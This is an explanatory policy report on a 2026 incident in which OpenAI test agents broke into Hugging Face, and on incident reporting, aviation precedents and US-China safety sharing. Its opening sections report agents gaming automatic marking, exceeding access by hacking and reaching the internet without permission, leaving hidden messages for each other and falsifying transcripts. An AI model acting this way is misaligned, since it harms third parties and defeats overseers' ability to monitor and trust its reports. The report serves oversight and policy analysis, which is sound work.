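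### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

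In that first notice, OpenAI (2026) named one of the models involved, described the attack in outline and called its findings preliminary. It had already told another company about a flaw in that company's software, but it did not name the software until an update on 28 July. This gave the company at least a week to work on a repair before attackers knew which software to target. OpenAI also disclosed in the update that the agents had used four accounts on other services, and it promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

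Many people in the industry wanted OpenAI to release more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as asking for far more information so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face then released its own 23-page report. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's update had seven bullet points.

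OpenAI's researchers gave more detail on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. According to the Center for AI Safety, the main news was that agents in separate tests had been leaving messages for one another since May without the testers noticing.

Some people at OpenAI had noticed warning signs before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes those included in a 37-page technical report that the company published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool's alert led staff to the messages again, but those on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that the company's current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning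 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but no such system was running on these tests.

The report left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Forlini also pointed out that it contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems. But Platformer noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish even this much. OpenAI's disclosures may also have made it easier for other companies to report incidents. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

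### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a separate 91-page report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

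OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in had spread or how well the company had investigated itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of these terms.

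The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The original plan was for two days on site, which would have produced a much weaker report. They got the extra time and data because OpenAI was willing to provide them.

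OpenAI said in its first notice that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding was that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A developer who had read only the first notice might have secured the answers and left the marking system exposed. The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that 700 of them had joined the attack.

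The investigators had some doubts about the evidence. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the only falsifications the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule that out. In October METR argued that developers should treat tools for recording agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

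The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no additional information that was important to the investigators' conclusions. This assurance is valuable because the investigators had seen the original transcripts, but it covers only the questions they were free to ask. They also admit that, as with METR's risk report, wanting to keep companies cooperating affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

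Critics thought the terms ruled out a full inquiry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described METR's review as brief and confined to specific questions, as METR itself had. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that everyone they knew of who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

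A New York Times report in September strengthened their case. The newspaper had seen company emails and reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The managers' conduct was outside the seven questions, so METR and Redwood could not have told the public about it.

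### The lesson and the log

The safety knowledge in the OpenAI case fits in a few sentences. Agents were most likely to misbehave when they had a seemingly impossible task and a lot of computing power to use on it. OpenAI's models had never solved 22 percent of the tasks in the test, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Developers can therefore reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible and monitor tests as closely as they monitor products. Every developer could use this advice, and it wouldn't help anyone attack a company.

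The logs are much more dangerous because they contain previously unknown software flaws, working exploits for them, and login details of people who had nothing to do with the test. Anyone who obtained the logs before the flaws were fixed and the passwords changed could have repeated parts of the attack.

The transcripts may also contain trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts and part of one agent's name. The length of a transcript gives competitors an idea of how much computing power OpenAI lets its agents use. A large collection of unedited reasoning would be even more valuable to a competitor, who could use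 it for distillation. A hundred short passages would be far too few for that, so the limit of 30 looks stricter than necessary, unless particular passages revealed something about OpenAI's training methods.

Disclosing the missed warnings of May and June would reveal neither a usable attack nor a trade secret. A company would hide such facts out of embarrassment and fear of lawsuits, which are poor reasons to keep them from other developers, who may be ignoring similar warnings.

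Few people need the whole record. Hugging Face needed the technical details at once to find out what the agents had reached. The maker of the flawed software needed to know about the flaw, but not about the agents' reasoning. Other developers needed to know the causes and which safeguards failed, preferably before they next ran a similar test. The public had a claim to know how serious the attack was and whether OpenAI could have prevented it. An investigator needs to see everything, because the only way to tell whether a company's summary is honest is to check it against the logs.

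### How aviation keeps safety apart from blame

Countries have long had rules for handling such records after air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains these rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but only in separate proceedings.

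The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, can each send a representative. Investigators must be independent and have unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. Those countries then get a draft report and normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators can change the report in response or attach the comments to it, but the airline and the manufacturer have no right to delete a finding, as OpenAI did.

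The final report is public and should appear within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the country is supposed to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Annex 13 protects much of the raw evidence, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and the investigators' own opinions. The report may include only the parts relevant to its analysis. A court can get the rest only if the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. If investigators suspect sabotage, they must tell the security authorities.

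OpenAI had no such separation between learning and blame. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena about two days before it published its report, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley later sent its chief executive 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Duball mentions a class action that accuses the company of breaking California's computer-crime law. Opposing lawyers could use anything OpenAI admitted in its report, which gave the company a strong reason to admit less. By contrast, American law keeps National Transportation Safety Board accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Plaintiffs can still sue an airline, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

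Annex 13 protects recordings and statements partly so that pilots and witnesses will speak freely. That reason also applies to the nine OpenAI researchers who talked to the investigators, but not to the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI withheld for commercial reasons. There may also be a safety reason to withhold some transcripts. If they reach the internet, developers may unknowingly train later models on them, and those models could learn how to hide misbehaviour.

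Annex 13 also depends on governments to follow it. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators helped their Chinese colleagues read the cockpit voice recorder. More than three years later, China had not published a final report.

### Why confidential systems receive more reports

An investigation usually begins after something has gone badly wrong. To learn from smaller mistakes, aviation relies on people to report their own. The United States began collecting these reports systematically after a preventable crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

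The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program in 1975 for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details and puts a selection of the reports in a public database. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

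In 2001 Denmark changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Its air traffic service received about 15 reports in the previous year and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Publicity and easier forms may explain part of the increase, but controllers had probably not reported most of these mistakes before because they feared the consequences.

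AI companies have also disclosed failures to outsiders in confidence. METR's risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. But anonymity protects an AI company less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies could have had an incident with a very advanced model, so an expert might recognise the company from the description. The nuclear incident reporting system avoids this problem by restricting who can read its reports. An AI incident reporting system might need to do the same for detailed reports and publish only the lessons.

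### What current laws require

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report to a government office, which has little duty to tell anyone else. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, and has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reports on the general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

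| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authorities | No automatic publication |
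| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
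| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the duty for general-purpose models already applies.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside both state laws, as the Institute for Progress noted. Nobody died or was injured, so the closest trigger in California is deception. That trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify their transcripts, but Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the full report that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their attempts were mostly aimed at the automatic marking, and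 a company could reasonably argue that this did not meet the trigger.

The EU code fits better because it expressly covers cyberattacks. However, the AI Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market, and an internal prototype carried out most of this attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Lawyers could argue about whether that was enough to require a report.

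OpenAI published its notice one day after connecting its agents with the attack, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI's staff had failed to recognise one in June. A duty to report near misses might have made someone look harder at the June alert. It would also produce many trivial reports, and the receiving office would need experts to pick out the important ones.

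Other developers get very little from these arrangements. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and publishes only a combined, anonymous summary once a year. This protects trade secrets and details that an attacker could use, but the summary would come far too late for a laboratory planning a similar test the following week. The state could keep the logs confidential and still send developers a one-page warning about the cause. These laws also do little to get warnings to rival countries. Such warnings might have to go through something like the incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

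### Auditors under the White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, and let outsiders assess their controls. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review internal progress reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

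The commitments had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments that Duball and Stan describe would require a company to report an incident to the government or other developers.

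An auditor could still prevent some incidents. For example, an auditor who visited OpenAI in June might have found that its hacking tests were running without the monitoring it used elsewhere. But the companies hire the auditors, who will want to keep their clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will check the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict requirements.

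A bipartisan House bill would partly settle who sees the data. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to security audits, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to an account published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Accreditation could keep out incompetent firms, but auditors would also need a legal right to a company's records. With that right, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack could have started with the agents' first messages in May instead of the period OpenAI chose.

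## Should the United States and China share AI safety knowledge?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have published little about how either will work. They seem to want different things from the talks, and American experts disagree about how much technical knowledge the United States should offer.

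### What the two governments have agreed

China announced an AI dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May, but the United States made no similar statement at the time, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the think tank CSIS. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides did not discuss US chip export controls.

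President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but called the technology "AI" throughout.

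The difference may be only branding, but outside the White House, "superintelligence" usually means an AI system far more capable than any human. An official who didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary model could therefore claim it was not a superintelligence incident.

Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep humans in charge of the technology. But Xinhua included no such plan in its September bulletin or its account of the next summit.

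That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that neither government had put this in a written statement after the talks.

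### How the incident channel might work

Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Almost two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

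Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them. The Americans could quickly explain that it was an accident and list the internet addresses the agent was using, so that Chinese engineers could block them. The Americans could do this without explaining how the agent was built.

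China would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also call it an accident. The message would be more convincing if it arrived before China noticed the break-in, or if blocking the addresses stopped the break-in.

The American government can only share what it knows. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it probably had no legal duty to report the attack. China's government may be better informed about domestic accidents. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Those rules may be too old to cover escaped agents, however.

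People also need practice using such a channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Center for American Progress concedes that earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a mixed record. If officials had already used the channel for a few minor incidents, they would know whom to call and what a normal message looked like.

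The Center for American Progress suggested that the United States start the dialogue with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese officials ask questions. The briefing would have revealed little new information, since OpenAI and outside investigators had already published long reports on the attack. American officials would have had to decide in advance which questions they would refuse to answer, especially about unpatched software flaws.

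### What China wants from the talks

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions. The post demanded proof that American rules bound American companies and called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" (translation quoted by the Center for American Progress). The concern is understandable, because if the United States can call any Chinese advance a safety problem, safety talks become another way to hold China back.

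Some AI developments are clearly commercial competition, such as a cheaper chatbot, and others are clearly security threats, such as an agent that hides from its developer. Claude Mythos Preview was harder to classify because it was both a valuable product and a powerful tool for attacking software. If Washington restricted a Chinese model with the same abilities as a safety measure, it could be sincere, and so could Beijing in calling the restriction protectionism.

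The Center for American Progress proposes starting with a narrow definition of a genuine threat and widening it later. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The two sides may struggle to agree on even a narrow definition, because Chinese experts and officials use "loss of control" in several senses.

After Xi's visit to Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was describing the Chinese position on the whole relationship, but his principle would rule out Anthropic's strategy of using chip controls to extend the American lead in AI.

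Xi Jinping called for openness at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China set up in 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, observers widely took him to mean open-weight models. The think tank also calls for openness, but it means publishing research on alignment and control while American companies keep their best models closed. The two governments could therefore sign a declaration in favour of openness and still pursue nearly opposite policies.

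Their positions are closer on control. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable", which some experts read as a hint that China might restrict open-weight models if they became dangerous. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to want control, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The center suspects the party worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is an American guess about Chinese motives, but the escapes and hacking that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 would make the worry reasonable.

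China would prefer a larger forum for setting rules. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether the new arrangement, with its focus on safety and warnings, meant that China was moving towards the narrower American approach (Sputnik, *China's Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism*, 2026, in Chinese). China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Wu and Feng, Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese).

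Chinese academics have sounded more enthusiastic. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), published after the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

### Four American and British-American proposals

Four proposals from outside government differ mainly in how much technical detail the United States should share. The Center for American Progress would share the most. It wants both governments to declare the latest research on alignment and control "an existentially important public good" and to commit to publishing it. In the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) favour selective cooperation on testing and safeguards. RAND would mostly avoid technical subjects. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists subjects that experts can discuss in unofficial meetings with little risk of leaks.

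| Proposal | Share | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | All new research on alignment and control | Other proprietary technology |
| Knight and Singer | How to organise tests; filters and limits on use | Specific testing tactics; how models work inside; hazardous biology and chemistry |
| RAND | Risk management, danger thresholds, experience of incident reporting | Most technical methods |
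| Guest and Williams | Governance, published research on risks, a few technical safety methods, tests for evading oversight | Tests of offensive abilities; methods that also make models more useful |

Knight and Singer distinguish how to run a safety test from what the test contains. For example, researchers can measure whether a model helps people make a dangerous substance by having volunteers make a harmless one that requires similar skills, some with the model's help and some without. The two countries could discuss how to choose the harmless substance and secure the laboratory without revealing how their experts get the most help out of the model.

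Some people cite gene editing as a precedent for China adopting foreign safety standards. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. This shows that China will sometimes adopt such standards, but it gave up little by doing so, because it was not competing with other countries to produce gene-edited babies.

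Knight and Singer also think it matters who takes part. They blame the failure of the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent diplomats. They would bring in researchers close to the Chinese government, such as those at Shanghai AI Lab, which tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk in 2025. People who have run such tests could judge whether the advice they received was good.

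RAND is more cautious because technical safety work can have unexpected uses. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. Better control of AI might also encourage China's military to rely on systems that are safer than before but still not safe enough.

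Avoiding technical subjects greatly reduces these risks but also reduces the benefit. For example, the two countries could agree that a developer must stop if its model learns to evade oversight, but a laboratory that didn't know how to test for this would continue, believing it was complying. The United States could still learn from nontechnical talks, for instance about China's experience with incident reporting.

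Guest and Williams distinguish leaks that spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI from leaks that reveal how capable a country's AI already is. Disclosing a safety practice can cause the second kind. If a laboratory mentions that it has started testing whether its models can help make pathogens, its rivals may guess that its newest model is good at biology.

They would share technical details of tests for abilities that help an AI system escape its developer, such as copying itself to another computer. They would be more careful with tests of offensive abilities, because these draw out skills a rival could use in an attack, whereas no country has much use for an AI system it can't control. This distinction made more sense in 2024 than it does now. OpenAI's agents escaped by hacking, so a test of a model's ability to escape may also measure its ability to attack other computers.

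Guest and Williams also suggest three technical fields that seem unlikely to make AI more capable: how AI systems interact with one another, how to stop them from seeking power, and how to detect when they behave abnormally. The suggestions are sensible, but they rest on argument rather than measurement, and Ren and colleagues found that arguments were a poor guide to which safety research was separate from capability.

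Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports coordinating with China while keeping export controls on chips. The two policies can coexist because access to chips limits how much AI a country can build, while safety knowledge affects how carefully the country builds it. But China may be reluctant to coordinate with a country that is openly trying to keep it behind.

### The case against sharing

Opponents of sharing can point to China's record. Even the Center for American Progress writes that Beijing has long appropriated foreign companies' intellectual property to help Chinese companies, and American agencies accuse six Chinese firms of distilling American models. A Chinese company that received a method for making its models more honest could use it to make them more persuasive or more obedient to the state. RAND gives the example of human feedback, which can be used to train a model to follow Communist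 Party ideology as easily as to support freedom and equality.

China might also give little in return. In January 2025 RAND judged that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety, so an equal exchange would be hard to arrange even if both sides were honest. A promise to publish all new alignment research would also be hard to check, because each country could see what the other had published but not what it had withheld. A laboratory in either country could publish its second-best method and keep the best one.

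Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions just to get China to hold a dialogue. If the United States eased a useful restriction to keep the talks going, the harm from easing it would count against whatever it learned from them.

Some people think the AI race matters so much that even a small risk of helping China is too great. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Bessent also proposed the alert system that month. The two positions are consistent if warnings about accidents have little effect on who wins.

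Safer Chinese models would also be stronger competitors. According to American government research cited by Knight and Singer, DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. This gives a bank a good reason to buy an American model, and it would have less reason if American researchers helped DeepSeek fix the problem. But until somebody fixes it, criminals can use the Chinese model against anyone, including Americans.

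### Does better alignment give a lasting advantage?

The Center for American Progress answers the competitive objection by claiming that stronger alignment and control techniques don't give a country or company a long-term advantage. It argues that keeping the best technique secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a system they can't control. That is a good reason to share the technique, but it doesn't show that the technique has no competitive value, since a company can profit from a secret even if publishing it would make everyone safer.

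Alignment methods can have large commercial value. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent has a 5 percent chance of departing from its instructions at each step of a 50-step job, and that one departure ruins the job. The agent would complete about 8 percent of its jobs correctly. If an alignment method lowered the chance to 1 percent per step, the agent would complete about 61 percent correctly, and customers would pay far more for it.

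It is harder to say how long such an advantage lasts. The rapid spread of human feedback supports the think tank's claim, but it is weak evidence of how long a company could have kept the method secret, because OpenAI had already published the basic version.

RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of only months could still be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. If AI tools let a laboratory do six months of research in one, a four-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old speed. But a rival with equally good tools would also rediscover the method sooner, so the lead would last fewer months.

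The companies' behaviour suggests that they value some alignment knowledge much more than the rest. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped publish a general theory of training, but OpenAI kept private the data and exercises it had used to make a model more truthful. The think tank's claim is therefore most convincing for warnings, monitoring methods and general theory, and least convincing for a new training recipe, which might give its owner a valuable lead for a year or so.

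### Publishing without a deal

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing some safety research even if China published nothing, because Chinese laboratories would be less likely to lose control of their models. To see when this would be true, let *b* be the benefit to the publishing country from its rival having fewer accidents, *c* its loss from helping a competitor, and *r* what a country gains by reading the other's research.

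A country that publishes changes its own position by *b* − *c*, whatever the other country does. If both publish, each ends up with *b* − *c* + *r*. There are three possibilities:

- If *c* is less than *b*, a country should publish even if it gets nothing back.
- If *c* is between *b* and *b* + *r*, publishing alone is a loss, but both countries gain if both publish.
- If *c* is more than *b* + *r*, even a fair exchange leaves each country worse off.

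For example, suppose *b* = 3 and *r* = 4. If sharing a warning loses a country 2 points, it is worth publishing even if the other country shares nothing. If sharing a method loses 5 points, a country that publishes alone ends up 2 points worse off, but both countries gain 2 points from an exchange. A training recipe should stay secret if sharing it loses 8 points.

Doubts about whether China would reciprocate are therefore decisive only in the middle case. Even then, a country can publish one result at a time and stop if the other side gives nothing in return. When the United States loses almost nothing by sharing a warning, waiting for China to agree would only leave Chinese laboratories more likely to have an accident.

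The benefit *b* could fall to zero or below if Chinese developers used the extra safety to move faster. It could also be larger than expected, because many people outside China use Chinese open-weight models. The Center for American Progress points out that these models might incorporate alignment research that American laboratories published.

Sharing AI safety knowledge would do more to prevent accidents than misuse. Criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they download, but a hospital that uses the same model to sort its records has no reason to make it less reliable.

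## How could an international agency decide what to share and with whom?

The United States and China can settle individual cases between themselves, but an agency with dozens of members needs written rules because its staff would hold secrets belonging to rival companies and governments that spy on one another. Researchers have published several sets of rules for such agencies. These rules differ most on how to treat knowledge that makes AI both safer and more capable.

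### Three published designs

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell the other members of the international network of government AI institutes. For any information that might be useful to the others, officials would ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. They would share it if both answers were no. A clear yes to either question would keep it from the network, though a government might still share it with a trusted ally. Officials would decide everything in between case by case.

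Thurnherr favors sharing evaluation software, standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. Governments would withhold model weights, trade secrets and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Detailed evaluation methods, early safety research and forecasts of AI capabilities fall in between. Timing can matter as much as content. An institute would withhold its test results for an unreleased model but could consider sharing them after the release, when they are less likely to upset the developer.

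Officials could start using these rules immediately. But both questions are about risk, so they give officials no reason to favor a method that could stop a foreign model from escaping over one that would save foreign researchers a week's work. Thurnherr also had a mostly friendly group of governments in mind, and China is not a member of the network.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a treaty for governments that distrust each other. The treaty would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

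A limit on computing power is not enough by itself because training methods keep improving, so the draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need 10²⁴/3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years, which is below the 10²² operations at which the treaty starts to require monitoring.

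The agency would label restricted research either "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the agency review it. Nobody could fund, publish, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research. A division with a representative from each member state would decide where the boundary lies. In an emergency the agency's director-general could move it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

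The article on research contains no exemption for alignment techniques, although the agency could exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been a hard case, since it improved the training of general-purpose models and made them far more useful. A cautious representative might have voted to prohibit it. Such a prohibition would make it harder to meet the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt. These include a strong field of alignment research with years of success, which needs people who can publish and teach.

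The agency would give the two main rivals, the United States and China, everything it received or produced, unfiltered, so neither would need to wonder what inspectors had told the other. This arrangement would be riskier for other members. For example, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data, and the agency would pass information about the run to the US and Chinese governments, whose own companies compete with it.

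Proposals for a single laboratory involve the most secrecy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds security clearances and regular tests of the laboratory's defences.

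Reviewers would vet MAGIC's findings before passing them on, even to researchers in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this. The laboratory might learn how to keep a model equally capable while shrinking the part of it that nobody understands. Inside the laboratory that would improve safety, but outsiders could apply the technique to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful.

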